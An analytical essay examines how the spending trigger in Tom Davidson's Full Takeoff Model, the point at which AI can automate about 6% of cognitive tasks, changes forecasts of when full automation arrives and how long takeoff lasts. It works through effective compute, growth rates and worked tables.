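# How the spending trigger in AI takeoff models affects predicted arrival dates and takeoff duration

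## The spending trigger and the model it belongs to

AI takeoff models try to forecast how quickly artificial intelligence will go from automating a small part of the world's cognitive work to automating all of it. They need to model spending because the chips and researchers behind AI progress are expensive, and forecasts depend heavily on how much people will spend on them. One approach is to assume that spending grows at roughly its recent pace until AI can automate a set share of cognitive work, then grows faster because investors and governments recognise how much AI is worth. That share is the spending trigger.

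The main example comes from the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson developed at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) calls the moment of recognition "wake up" and places it at the point where AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, wrote the model's code. Its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where anyone can change the inputs and see how the forecast changes. To interpret the 6% figure, one needs to know how Davidson counts tasks and what AI needs in order to do them, both of which depend on a quantity called effective compute.

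### Effective compute

Training an AI system takes a huge number of arithmetic steps, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The notation 1e24 means a 1 followed by 24 zeros. The largest published training run by mid-2022, for Google's language model PaLM, took 2e24 to 3e24 FLOP.

A raw count leaves out the fact that algorithms improve, so that a FLOP buys more ability each year. Davidson's measure puts this in by multiplying three things:

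effective compute = dollars spent on the training run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Multiplying dollars spent by FLOP per dollar gives the physical computation. Multiplying that by algorithmic efficiency gives the computation the same job would have needed with 2020 algorithms. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 algorithms might be worth ten with 2020 algorithms, which would make algorithmic efficiency 10 in 2025.

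This relies on a substantial assumption, that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AI that does all cognitive work using only the ideas of 2020, given a few years for experts to experiment with it. Davidson supposes that every later idea only reduces the amount of computation needed. He lists this among the limitations of his framework, along with the absence of training data as an input. Someone who thinks full automation needs a new kind of algorithm, which no quantity of chips could replace, will find the model of little use.

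Because effective compute is a product, its growth rate is a sum. Write E for effective compute, D for dollars, P for FLOP per dollar and A for algorithmic efficiency. Then:

ln E = ln D + ln P + ln A

The growth rate of any quantity is the rate at which its logarithm changes over time, so

g(E) = g(D) + g(P) + g(A)

This is exact only for continuous growth rates, which Davidson uses throughout. A quantity growing at a continuous rate g multiplies by e^g in a year, so a rate of 40% means a factor of 1.49, not 1.40. Dividing 0.69 by the rate gives the doubling time in years, and dividing the rate by 2.3 gives orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year.

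Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which spending on the largest run grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. Effective compute then grows at 110% a year, or a little under half an order of magnitude. If full automation needs a million times more effective compute than some weaker AI, it arrives about 13 years later.

Davidson further divides the spending term into the money the world spends on chips and the share of the world's chips that goes into the largest run. World chip production can grow only as fast as people can build factories. The share can rise quickly, because one company can buy or borrow more of the existing chips, but it can't rise forever.

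### From a share of tasks to an amount of computation

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that the human brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. For a plumber, this includes inspecting the problem and choosing a plan, but not the physical repair. Each task's weight is its share of all pay for cognitive tasks in 2020. So 6% of tasks means tasks that earned 6% of that pay, which might be many small clerical tasks or a few well-paid specialist ones. The weights stay fixed, and tasks invented after 2020 don't count.

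The weights can be roughly converted into money. World output was about $100 trillion when Davidson wrote, and about half of that went to workers. By his arithmetic, AI that could automate 1% of tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year, and AI that could automate 20% would be worth about $10 trillion a year. The same calculation for the trigger's 6% gives $3 trillion a year. The conversion overstates the value in one respect, because many jobs mix thinking with physical work, and understates it in another, because AI might do more of each task than the people it replaced.

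"Readily" limits how much engineering and workflow change a task may require before AI can perform it. The changes must be profitable for organisations, which must also be able to finish them within a year if they make them a priority.

Davidson counts a task as automatable only when AI can do it and there is enough computing power to replace everyone doing it. If an AI system could perform half of all cognitive tasks but the world had only enough chips to run one copy, it could not automate those tasks, because one copy can't replace hundreds of millions of workers. In his simulations, the supply of chips for running AI rarely limits automation.

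The model links training to tasks with a curve that gives the effective compute at which AI can perform each share of cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess is 1e36 FLOP for all tasks and 1e32 for 20% of them. The ratio between the two, four orders of magnitude, is the effective compute gap. The step from 1% to 20% is set at half the width of the gap, or two orders of magnitude, so 1% of tasks needs about 1e30 FLOP. The 6% trigger falls between 1e30 and 1e32. A straight line between those points on a logarithmic scale would put it near 3e30, roughly a million times the compute used to train PaLM.

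The gap of 10,000 is very uncertain, and Davidson allows anything from one order of magnitude to eight. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used about 300 times more effective compute than GPT-2, and he guesses that getting from 20% of tasks to all of them might take two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller gap. Studies relating brain volume to IQ imply that a brain ten times larger would gain around 120 IQ points, and since a model ten times larger needs perhaps a hundred times more training, two orders of magnitude might be enough. But this comparison doesn't account for how uneven machines' abilities are. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do. AI may likewise take over some tasks long before others, which widens the gap.

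The difficulty of fitting AI into the middle of someone's workflow is a reason to expect a narrower gap. If partial automation is awkward enough, AI will be nearly able to do whole jobs before it is much use for parts of them.

Davidson gives research its own curve, slightly lower than the one for the whole economy, because he expects designing chips and algorithms to be somewhat easier to automate. By the time AI can readily automate 20% of tasks in the economy, it may already have automated 40% of tasks in hardware and software research.

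### How the model runs

Epoch's mathematical account, the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, centres on three production functions, which are equations that calculate output from inputs. They cover ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes in capital, labour, effective compute, the current level of automation and a term for general productivity. All three use a form called CES (constant elasticity of substitution), in which a single number controls how far plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another.

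The model then advances in small time steps. At each step it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and uses the curve to find how many tasks AI can do. That level of automation raises the output of all three functions. More hardware research increases FLOP per dollar, more software research improves algorithms, and a larger economy provides more money for chips. These raise the effective compute of the next training run, and the loop repeats. Labour and general productivity follow fixed paths outside the loop.

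In Davidson's simplified formula, if AI takes over a fraction x of tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x) because people can concentrate on the rest. Output can rise further because AI can do its tasks in much greater volume than people did. The remaining human tasks limit this further gain, and under Davidson's best guess for that limit, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8.

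For 6% of tasks, the formula multiplies output by between 1.06 and 1.2. That is probably about the right size, although research will be somewhat further along than the economy as a whole, and the formula leaves out complications in the full model, such as tasks that only machinery can do. When the trigger fires, AI's own labour is adding perhaps a tenth to output, so any sharp bend in the forecast at that point comes from the assumption that people start spending faster.

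### Why Davidson expects a switch

Davidson thinks AI well short of full automation could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy, but investment in AI when he was writing was in the tens of billions. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the market for AI chips at about $20 billion a year and spending on software workers for leading AI systems at between $10 billion and $100 billion. The entire semiconductor industry, of which AI chips were a small part, took in only $550 billion. Davidson concludes that investors were greatly undervaluing AI and would not continue to do so.

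He has in mind the governments of powerful countries, the heads of large technology companies, and militaries. He thinks they will be convinced by the time AI is producing trillions of dollars a year, and probably much earlier, once impressive demonstrations make the possibility obvious. The money could come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from outsiders impressed by the demonstrations.

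Davidson models neither route. No firm in the Full Takeoff Model weighs the cost of a training run against its expected profit. Instead, Davidson specifies how fast spending grows before and after the trigger, and he fairly describes these as "hacky assumptions". The argument about trillions and billions gives a good reason to expect spending to speed up at some point, but a weaker reason to expect it to speed up all at once, and no reason to set the trigger at 6% rather than 2% or 15%.

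Davidson's trigger fires when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. In principle, it could fire when hardly anyone had yet put AI to work, and it would not fire if investors spent heavily on hope alone while AI could automate only 2%. Tasks are weighted by their economic value in 2020, which suggests that the 6% refers to the whole economy and not to research. A trigger based on research tasks would fire earlier at the same 6%, because AI reaches any given share of those tasks sooner.

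For his simulations, Davidson gave each parameter a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, which includes instructions for running the code, treats the three as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution. The code can also vary one parameter across its three values while holding the others at their best guesses, which is the clearest way to see the trigger's effect alone.

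### What changes at the trigger

Four growth rates change when AI reaches 6%. The rates below are continuous and annual. The two entries that run to 2030 come from the *Takeoff speeds report*'s projection of spending from 2022.

| Quantity | Before the trigger | After the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's chips in the largest training run | Up about 80-fold by 2030, then constant | 72% to 110% a year, up to a ceiling of about 10% of chips |
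| World spending on chips | Up about 5-fold by 2030, or 20% a year | 22% a year |
| Spending on hardware research | 4% a year | 17% a year |
| Spending on software research | 20% a year | 25% a year |

The biggest change is in the share of chips used for the largest training run. Davidson estimated in 2022 that this run could grow by three to four orders of magnitude just by taking a bigger share of existing chips. His 10% ceiling on that share corresponds to roughly 30% of the world's computing power working on one training run for four months. He expected ordinary growth in training budgets to use up about two of those orders of magnitude by 2030. After that, the largest run would grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips until the trigger fired, when its share could rise the rest of the way to the ceiling.

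Davidson's figures for how fast the share grows are inconsistent. One sentence in his summary gives both a roughly threefold rise each year and a growth rate of 72%. A threefold annual rise requires a continuous rate of 110%, while a rate of 72% only doubles the share each year. The longer report has the same inconsistency, with 110% where he reasons that the share might rise tenfold every two years and 75% where he adds up the totals. His overall estimate is that effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year straight after the trigger, falling to 0.4 once the share reaches its ceiling. The difference of 0.3 corresponds to a rate of about 70%, so that estimate must use the lower figure. Both figures are guesses, and he finds it conceivable that the share could rise a hundredfold in one year or take four years to rise tenfold.

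The growth rate of world spending on chips barely changes. Davidson got his 22% by averaging three rough comparisons: the revenue growth of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, the expansion of munitions production in the Second World War, and the time it takes to build a chip factory. He would be surprised by anything under 10% or over 40%.

Growth in hardware research has the largest proportional jump, from 4% to 17%. Davidson looked at American defence research, which grew at 15% between 1950 and 1962, and at recent research budgets at the chip designer NVIDIA and at ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. Those budgets were growing at 19% and 17% respectively. The jump takes years to produce better chips because progress depends on all the research ever done, a total that changes slowly. Growth in software research hardly changes, since Davidson estimates it was already 20%.

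After the trigger, the share of the world's computing power that runs AI systems on research also rises quickly, to a cap of about 20% of the world's chips for software research. The increase matters little while AI can do only 6% of tasks, but a good deal later.

All of these are changes in how fast spending grows, with no sudden jumps in the amount. Davidson worries that this makes the model too cautious about hardware research, where a surge of interest might double the budget at once before steadier growth resumed. He calls his numbers for the whole set "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

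### Arrival date and takeoff duration

The model's arrival date is the first year in which AI could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks. Takeoff duration is the number of years it takes to go from 20% to 100%. With Davidson's best guesses for the inputs, the arrival date is 2044 and takeoff lasts about five years, so AI reaches 20% around 2039. When Epoch let all the inputs vary at once, the medians were 2045 and 3.6 years.

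Davidson admits that starting the clock at 20% is fairly arbitrary. If it started at 5%, a single success such as self-driving vehicles could set it off, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. He thinks the switch in spending will very likely have happened by the time AI reaches 20%, and in the model it always has when the trigger is set at 6%.

People often call the arrival date the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but Davidson uses AGI to mean AI that can perform every cognitive task, whether or not there are enough chips to replace every worker. The two dates are usually close, but they can differ because a model that runs longer on each problem often does as well as one with much more training. With enough chips, an AI from a training run well short of 1e36 FLOP might therefore do all the world's cognitive work before anyone has trained AGI in his sense.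 Allowing for this brings his best-guess arrival date forward by about five years.

Both outputs also describe what AI could do if organisations adopted it. The model includes no delay between building an AI system and putting it to work, apart from the year of adjustment that "readily" allows, so the arrival date can come well before most office workers notice any change in their jobs.

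## Why an earlier trigger brings the arrival date forward

Effective compute grows slowly before the trigger, because spending does, and faster afterwards. With an earlier trigger, more of the growth happens at the faster rate, so full automation arrives sooner even though it requires the same amount of effective compute. How much sooner depends on the difference between the two rates, and three growth rates are enough for a first estimate.

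The calculation leaves out the feedback in which AI takes over research tasks and speeds up its own development, so it shows the effect of spending alone. The omission matters less in the early years because, by the *Takeoff speeds report*'s estimate, AI contributes less to software and hardware research than the growth in human effort does until AI can do about 25% of tasks.

### Three stretches of growth

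The time to full automation is still distance divided by speed, but the trigger splits the distance into three parts, each with its own speed.

The clock can start at any convenient point. From there, effective compute has to rise by D orders of magnitude to reach full automation (D stands for distance here, not dollars as before). The trigger lies x orders away. The three stretches are:

- Before the trigger, effective compute grows at g0 orders of magnitude a year. Covering x orders takes x/g0 years.
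- After the trigger, training runs take a rapidly growing share of the world's chips, and effective compute grows at g1. This lasts for H orders and takes H/g1 years.
- Once the share reaches its ceiling, growth falls back to g2, which is slower than g1 but still faster than g0. The remaining D − x − H orders take (D − x − H)/g2 years.

Adding these gives the arrival time:

T = x/g0 + H/g1 + (D − x − H)/g2

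To see what the trigger does, collect the terms that contain x:

T = x(1/g0 − 1/g2) + H/g1 + (D − H)/g2

Only the first term depends on where the trigger is, so each order of magnitude by which the trigger comes earlier brings the arrival date forward by 1/g0 − 1/g2 years. Moving the trigger one order earlier removes an order from the stretch before the trigger, where each takes 1/g0 years, and adds one to the stretch after the scale-up, where each takes 1/g2 years.

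An earlier trigger brings the arrival date forward only by giving chip production, hardware research and software research more years of faster growth. Surprisingly, the rush to build bigger training runs doesn't contribute, although it is the most dramatic change at the trigger. The rush can happen only once, and it multiplies the largest training run by the same factor whether it starts early or late. Either way, that increase is complete by the arrival date.

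H is the total rise in effective compute while the share is growing. It includes gains from more and better chips and from better algorithms, whereas the room for scale-up counts only the growth in the share.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, effective compute grows by 0.25 orders of magnitude a year before the trigger. After the trigger it grows by 0.7 a year for two orders of magnitude, then by 0.4 a year. The two later rates are Davidson's overall estimates. The example starts when AI can automate 1% of tasks. On Davidson's best-guess curve, automating 20% of tasks takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute than at the start, and full automation takes six.

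| Trigger | Years before the trigger | Years of scale-up | Years after scale-up | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of tasks | 8.0 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 15.9 years |
| 1% of tasks | 0.0 | 2.9 | 10.0 | 12.9 years |

The earlier trigger brings full automation forward by three years. The formula gives the same answer directly: an order of magnitude takes 4 years before the trigger and 2.5 years at the end, so each order saves 1.5 years, and there are two of them. (The earlier trigger also stretches the time between 20% and full automation, from 7.9 years to 10.)

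The trigger came eight years earlier and arrival only three. The general rule follows from the fact that a trigger w years away lies g0 × w orders away. Each year by which the trigger comes earlier saves

1 − g0/g2

years. Here that is 1 − 0.25/0.4, or 0.375. Replacing a year of growth at 0.25 with a year at 0.4 gains 0.15 orders of magnitude, and the world would otherwise have needed 0.375 years at the end to cover those. As long as there is some growth before the trigger, the arrival date moves by less than the trigger does.

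Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* considers whether it would be good to scale up training runs now to leave less room for a sudden jump later. One argument against this is that very large runs might wake investors up and bring advanced AI forward "by many years". With the rates in the example, waking investors up ten years sooner would bring arrival forward by a little under four years. That is still a lot of lost preparation time, but "many years" would require either a very early trigger or a good deal of extra help from automated research.

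### When training runs are still scaling up at arrival

The scale-up cancels out only if it finishes before full automation arrives. If the trigger comes late, or the room for scale-up is very large, the largest run may still be taking a growing share of the world's chips when AI reaches 100% of tasks. There is then no third stretch, and the arrival time is

T = x/g0 + (D − x)/g1

When the scale-up doesn't finish in time, each order of magnitude taken out of the first stretch moves into the fast one, saving 1/g0 − 1/g1 years. With the example's rates, that is 4 − 1.4, or about 2.6 years, compared with 1.5 years when the scale-up finishes in time. The saving is larger because an earlier trigger also lets the world use room for scale-up that a later one would leave unused.

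How likely this is depends on how much room the share has left to grow. Davidson expected one to two orders of magnitude to be left by 2030, and the Full Takeoff Model uses a median of about one. During the scale-up, effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, of which the growing share contributes 0.3. The share therefore takes 3.3 years to use up one order of magnitude of room, and effective compute rises by 2.3 orders of magnitude in that time. The example's H of 2 corresponds to a little less than one order of magnitude of room, close to the model's median.

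With everything else in the example unchanged, more room has this effect:

| Room for scale-up | Arrival, trigger at 20% | Arrival, trigger at 1% | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order | 15.5 years | 12.5 years | 3.0 |
| 2 orders | 13.7 years | 10.0 years | 3.7 |
| 3 orders | 13.7 years | 8.6 years | 5.1 |

With one order of magnitude of room to scale up, the scale-up finishes with either trigger. With two, it finishes if the trigger is at 1% but not if it is at 20%, so the time saved lies between the values the two formulas give. With three, it doesn't finish with either trigger. Davidson thought there might be that much room only if AI reached the 20% mark before 2030, while training runs were still small compared with the world's stock of chips.

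If the scale-up finishes before arrival, its speed has no effect on the arrival date. Let S be the room for scale-up, in orders of magnitude. By the time of arrival, the share has contributed S orders in total, and everything else has contributed g2 orders for each year since the trigger. The time from the trigger to arrival is therefore (D − x − S)/g2, which does not depend on how fast the share grew. If the room is one order, the arrival date is the same whether the share takes two years or four to grow tenfold. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the growth rate at about 75% a year in some places and about 110% in another. This difference does not affect the arrival date unless full automation comes within a few years of the trigger, before the scale-up finishes.

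### Why the saving is limited

Going from 20% of tasks to 1% sounds like an enormous change. In effective compute it is a factor of 100, out of the factor of a million that separates 1% from full automation. The model's curve sets the distance from 1% to 20% at half the effective compute gap, and that caps what the trigger can do. If the scale-up finishes in time, the most that can be saved by moving the trigger across this range is

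(gap ÷ 2) × (1/g0 − 1/g2)

With Davidson's best-guess gap of four orders of magnitude and the example's rates, an earlier trigger can bring arrival forward by at most the three years already found. A six-order gap would raise that limit to 4.5 years. A one-order gap leaves only half an order of magnitude between 1% and 20%. That half order saves more time because training runs would still be scaling up at arrival, but the total saving is only about 1.3 years.

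The largest gap Davidson considers plausible, eight orders of magnitude, doesn't fit this calculation. With full automation at 1e36 FLOP, it would put automation of 1% of tasks at 1e24 FLOP, less than Google had used to train PaLM, so a 1% trigger would have fired by 2022.

Most people who move the trigger will start from 6% rather than one end of the range. If automation rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 6% would be about half an order of magnitude above 1%. On Davidson's curve, each order of magnitude unlocks more tasks than the one before, so 6% must be further along, perhaps close to one order above 1%. In the example, a 6% trigger would then give arrival after 13.6 to 14.4 years. Lowering it to 1% brings arrival forward by 0.75 to 1.5 years, and raising it to 20% delays arrival by 1.5 to 2.25 years. Raising the trigger can shift the date more because 6% is nearer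 the bottom of the range in compute.

The cap depends on the curve, and Davidson does not fully believe in the curve's spacing between 1% and 20%. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives his best guess that the distance from 1% to 20% is about as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, or larger. He used half because the wider spacing gives implausible results when full automation needs less compute. If full automation needs 1e30 FLOP and the gap from 20% to 100% is four orders of magnitude, equal spacing puts 1% of tasks at 1e22 FLOP, well below what companies had already used for training. AI should then already have been able to add much more than $500 billion a year to the economy, but its revenues were nowhere near that.

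This is a reasonable way to keep the model consistent across many scenarios, but it isn't evidence that the distance between the two triggers is two orders of magnitude in the best-guess scenario, where the problem doesn't arise. With full automation at 1e36, equal spacing puts 1% at 1e28, still thousands of times more than PaLM. The distance then doubles to four orders of magnitude, and the earlier trigger brings the arrival date forward by six years instead of three. Anyone who prefers Davidson's guess to his curve should think the trigger matters about twice as much as the model implies.

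### The same sum with the model's own rates

The rate of 0.25 before the trigger was chosen for convenience, but the *Takeoff speeds report* has enough information to calculate a rate from its components. Only three components grow between 2030 and the trigger, since the share of chips in the largest run stays constant over that period.

The first is world spending on chips, which Davidson expected to rise about fivefold between 2022 and 2030, or 20% a year. The report gives no separate rate for the years between 2030 and the trigger, so extending the 20% rate to those years is an assumption. The second is computation per dollar, which Davidson estimates doubles 5.2 times each time cumulative hardware research doubles. That research grows at 4% a year, so computation per dollar grows at 5.2 × 4%, or 21%. The third is algorithmic efficiency, which he assumes doubles 1.25 times each time cumulative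 software research doubles. That research grows at 20% a year, so efficiency grows at 25%.

The total is 66% a year. Dividing by 2.3 gives 0.29 orders of magnitude a year, slightly faster than the example assumed.

For a fair comparison, the rate after the scale-up has to come from the same model. Chip spending then grows at 22% a year and algorithms improve at 31%. For the total to reach Davidson's 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a continuous rate of 92%, computation per dollar has to grow at 39%. Davidson expects its growth to reach 88% eventually, but only after more than ten years. If hardware research had been growing steadily at 4% and switched to 17%, cumulative research would roughly double in the first ten years, and computation per dollar would grow by an average of 37% a year. So 0.4 is about right as an average over the first decade.

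Using 0.29 instead of 0.25 in the formula reduces the saving from 1.5 years per order of magnitude to about one. Two of the inputs are uncertain enough to change the saving a lot. Chip spending might not keep growing at 20% without a trigger, since the semiconductor industry's revenue grew at only 6% between 2012 and 2020. A footnote in the report also uses 7% growth in hardware research before the trigger, instead of 4%. The next table keeps everything else from the worked example and counts arrival times from when AI can automate 1% of tasks.

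| Growth before the trigger | Orders a year | Arrival, trigger at 20% | Arrival, trigger at 1% | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip spending 20%, hardware research 4% | 0.29 | 14.8 years | 12.9 years | About 2 |
| Chip spending 6%, hardware research 4% | 0.23 | 16.7 years | 12.9 years | About 4 |
| Chip spending 20%, hardware research 7% | 0.35 | 13.5 years | 12.9 years | Less than 1 |

The arrival date with a trigger at 1% is the same in every row, because timing starts at 1% and spending never grows at the slower rate. All of the uncertainty is about how long the world would have taken without the faster spending. If AI investment would keep growing quickly anyway, an earlier trigger should bring the arrival date forward only a little.

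The years before 2030 need separate handling. Davidson expected spending on the largest training run to rise about 400-fold before then, or 75% a year. Adding the growth in computation per dollar and in algorithms gives a total of 121% a year, or 0.53 orders of magnitude a year, which is faster than the 0.4 that follows the scale-up. The formula would then give a delay in full automation of about 0.6 years for each order of magnitude by which the trigger comes earlier.

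That result is wrong because the formula treats the scale-up after the trigger as fixed, but before 2030 its size depends on when the trigger fires. Most of the growth in training budgets in those years comes from using a larger share of the world's chips, which leaves less room to scale up after the trigger. Moving the trigger one order of magnitude earlier makes it fire 1.9 years sooner, when the share is almost three times smaller, so the scale-up that follows is almost three times larger.

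Leaving the growth of the share out of both rates avoids this mistake, because the share contributes the same total by the time of arrival, as long as it reaches its ceiling. The remaining growth is 0.29 orders of magnitude a year before the trigger and 0.4 afterwards. By the rule for years, moving the trigger one year earlier brings arrival forward by 1 − 0.29/0.4, or about 0.28 years. A trigger that fires 1.9 years earlier therefore brings arrival forward by about half a year.

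These rates also give rough calendar dates. Multiplying PaLM's 3e24 FLOP by 400 for spending, 5.4 for computation per dollar and 7.4 for algorithms gives about 5e28 FLOP of effective compute in 2030. Effective compute then grows by 0.29 orders of magnitude a year and reaches the 1% point in about 2034. A trigger at 1% gives full automation in about 2047, and a trigger at 20% gives about 2049. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which includes the feedback from automation and varies the inputs, gives a median date of 2045.

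The simple sum probably overstates the speed of progress even in a world without that feedback. When Davidson switched off the effect of automation in his simulation, going from 20% to 100% of tasks took 14 years, an average of 0.29 orders of magnitude a year over the four-order gap. The simulation includes delays that three constant rates leave out, such as the time new chips take to build up into a large stock.

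The average of 0.29 after the trigger matches the growth rate just calculated for the years before it, but this doesn't show that moving the trigger has no effect. The first figure comes from a simulation that includes those delays. The second comes from a sum that ignores them, and some of them would slow growth before the trigger too. The two-year estimate is the better guide to the size of the effect, though the simulation is a reason to lean towards the lower end of the range.

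## How the trigger changes the time from partial to full automation

Takeoff duration is the time between AI reaching 20% of tasks and full automation. An earlier trigger brings both dates forward, so takeoff gets longer if the 20% date moves more than the full automation date, and shorter if it moves less. The result depends on whether the trigger comes before or after the 20% date and on whether the faster growth continues or runs out.

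The worked example is enough to show how the trigger changes the time from partial to full automation. Its growth rate is 0.25, then 0.7, then 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes two orders of magnitude, and going from 20% to 100% takes four more.

### Steady growth after the trigger

Suppose training runs never take a bigger share of the world's chips, so growth rises from 0.25 to 0.4 at the trigger and stays there. With the trigger at 1% automation, AI reaches 20% automation after 5 years and 100% after 15. With the trigger at 20%, it reaches those levels after 8 and 18 years. The later trigger delays both dates by three years, but takeoff still lasts ten years because growth is at the faster rate for the entire period between 20% and 100%.

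This holds for any trigger before 20%. Someone who expects investors to bring only a lasting rise in chip production and research should expect the same takeoff whether the trigger is 2% or 15%.

### A trigger after 20%

If AI passes 20% automation before investors react, progress through the first part of the gap to full automation continues at the old rate of 4 years per order of magnitude, instead of 2.5. Takeoff therefore lengthens by 1.5 years for every order of magnitude between the 20% mark and the trigger. With steady growth after the trigger, a trigger one order of magnitude late makes takeoff last 11.5 years instead of 10. The late trigger doesn't change the date of 20% automation, so full automation is delayed by the same 1.5 years.

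Davidson thinks a trigger this late is very unlikely. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that automating 20% of tasks would be worth $10 trillion to $20 trillion a year, so investors would have to overlook a very large opportunity.

A short delay is easier to imagine, because AI might be able to do 20% of tasks for a year or two before companies reorganise enough for the revenue to appear, and investors might wait for that revenue before spending more. In two years at the slow rate, effective compute rises by half an order of magnitude, so a two-year delay would add about nine months to takeoff.

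### A rush that can happen only once

In the example, the largest run's share of the world's chips reaches its ceiling after 2.9 years of fast growth, and takeoff is shorter if those years fall after the 20% mark. All times in the next table are measured from when AI can automate 1% of tasks.

| Trigger | AI reaches 20% | Full automation | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tasks | 2.9 years | 12.9 years | 10.0 years |
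| One order of magnitude past 1% | 5.4 years | 14.4 years | 8.9 years |
| 20% of tasks | 8.0 years | 15.9 years | 7.9 years |
| One order of magnitude past 20% | 8.0 years | 17.4 years | 9.4 years |

With a trigger at 1% automation, the spending rush ends just as AI reaches 20%, so the whole gap from 20% to full automation is crossed at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. With a trigger at 20%, the rush covers the first half of the gap in 2.9 years, and the second half takes 5.0 years. A trigger one order of magnitude past 20% adds four slow years at the start of the gap. Takeoff is therefore shortest when the trigger is at 20%, but a later trigger always makes the arrival date later.

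The effect of an early trigger follows from adding up where the growth comes from. During takeoff, effective compute has to grow by the whole gap. Part of that can come from a rising share of the world's chips, and the rest comes at 0.4 orders a year. So, as long as the rush finishes before full automation,

takeoff duration = (gap − room for scale-up left at 20%) / g2

Each order of magnitude of room left when AI reaches 20% shortens takeoff by 2.5 years (1/0.4). The example has 0.86 orders of magnitude of room (2.9 years at 0.3 a year), which shortens takeoff by 2.1 years.

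On Davidson's curve, his 6% trigger is half to one order of magnitude above 1%. In the example, this trigger gives a takeoff of 8.9 to 9.5 years. Lowering it to 1% lengthens takeoff by half a year to a year, and raising it to 20% shortens takeoff by a year to a year and a half. If getting AI from 1% to 20% takes four orders of magnitude, as Davidson's best guess implies, the spending rush after a 6% trigger would end before AI reached 20%, and takeoff would last the full ten years.

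More room for scale-up makes takeoff shorter in general, but it doesn't always make the trigger matter more.

| Room for scale-up | Trigger at 1% | Trigger at 20% | Trigger one order past 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 years | 10.0 years | 11.5 years |
| 1 order | 9.6 years | 7.5 years | 9.0 years |
| 2 orders | 7.1 years | 5.7 years | 8.3 years |
| 3 orders | 5.7 years | 5.7 years | 8.3 years |

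If training runs' share of chips has room to grow by three orders of magnitude, it is still growing when full automation arrives, even with the trigger at 1%, so an early trigger doesn't slow takeoff. An early trigger slows takeoff only when that share stops growing before full automation.

These results are based on recognition happening at a single moment. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that published an explanation of Davidson's model, describes the single wake-up as a convenience and suggests that the real process is gradual and has already started. If so, some of the room to increase spending would be used up before 20% automation and some after it. Takeoff would then last longer than the minimum in the table, and shifting the whole process a few years earlier or later would change takeoff's length less than shifting a single wake-up does.

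### How much room there is

Davidson's estimate starts from a count of the world's chips. Drew Lohn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, spent about ten hours on the count. He estimated that all discrete GPUs, running nonstop for a year, would perform about 2e28 FLOP. (GPUs do most AI training, and discrete ones are separate parts, not built into a laptop's main chip.) Adding integrated GPUs raises the total to about 4e28, and adding ordinary processors, including those in phones, raises it to about 2e29. Davidson thinks any of these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

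His 10% ceiling for a single run is then 2e27 to 2e28 FLOP. PaLM used about 2e24, so there were three to four orders of magnitude of room in 2022.

He expected the largest training run to cost about $4 billion by 2030. By then, its share of the world's chips would have risen 80-fold, or 1.9 orders of magnitude, leaving room for one to two more orders of magnitude.

The lower figure is more plausible because it counts only discrete GPUs, as the Full Takeoff Model's median does. The higher one depends on manufacturers switching from phone and computer processors to AI chips, which Davidson expects to be harder. Each tenfold increase in room to grow changes the length of takeoff by about 2.5 years, so the tenfold uncertainty in the chip count alone could change it by more than moving the trigger from 1% to 20% does in the example.

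Davidson calculates how much room for growth would be left when AI can automate 20% of tasks, assuming that room stops shrinking in 2030. This is correct only if the spending trigger fires at 20% or later. If it fires at 6%, with one order of magnitude of room left, the spending rush would use up roughly half of that room before AI reaches 20% and the measured takeoff period begins.

The speed of the rush is also uncertain. Between 2012 and 2018, the computation used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold, or 210% a year compounded continuously. Davidson subtracts 30% for cheaper computation and 30% for growth in spending on chips. The remaining 150% a year is growth in the share of chips used for the largest runs, which at that rate rises tenfold in 18 months. He expects the rush after the trigger to be slower, because engineers will find it harder to spread one run across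 many more chips, and estimates that a tenfold rise will take about two years. At the example's rate of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, it would take a little over three years.

### One buyer and a very fast takeoff

The speed of the spending rush matters most when the gap between partial and full automation is small. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes how a rush could close the whole gap in about a year. One large buyer makes a deal with TSMC or NVIDIA for most of a year's chips and uses them for a training run 100 times larger than any before it. Davidson thinks this requires a gap of at most two orders of magnitude, room to grow training runs by at least two orders of magnitude, and a fast scale-up.

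The next table gives takeoff durations with the trigger at 20%, for three speeds at which the share of chips might grow.

| Gap | Room | Tenfold in 3.3 years | Tenfold in 2 years | 100-fold in 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 orders | 1 order | 7.5 years | 7.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 4 orders | 2 orders | 5.7 years | 5.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 2 orders | 1 order | 2.9 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
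| 2 orders | 2 orders | 2.9 years | 2.2 years | 0.8 years |

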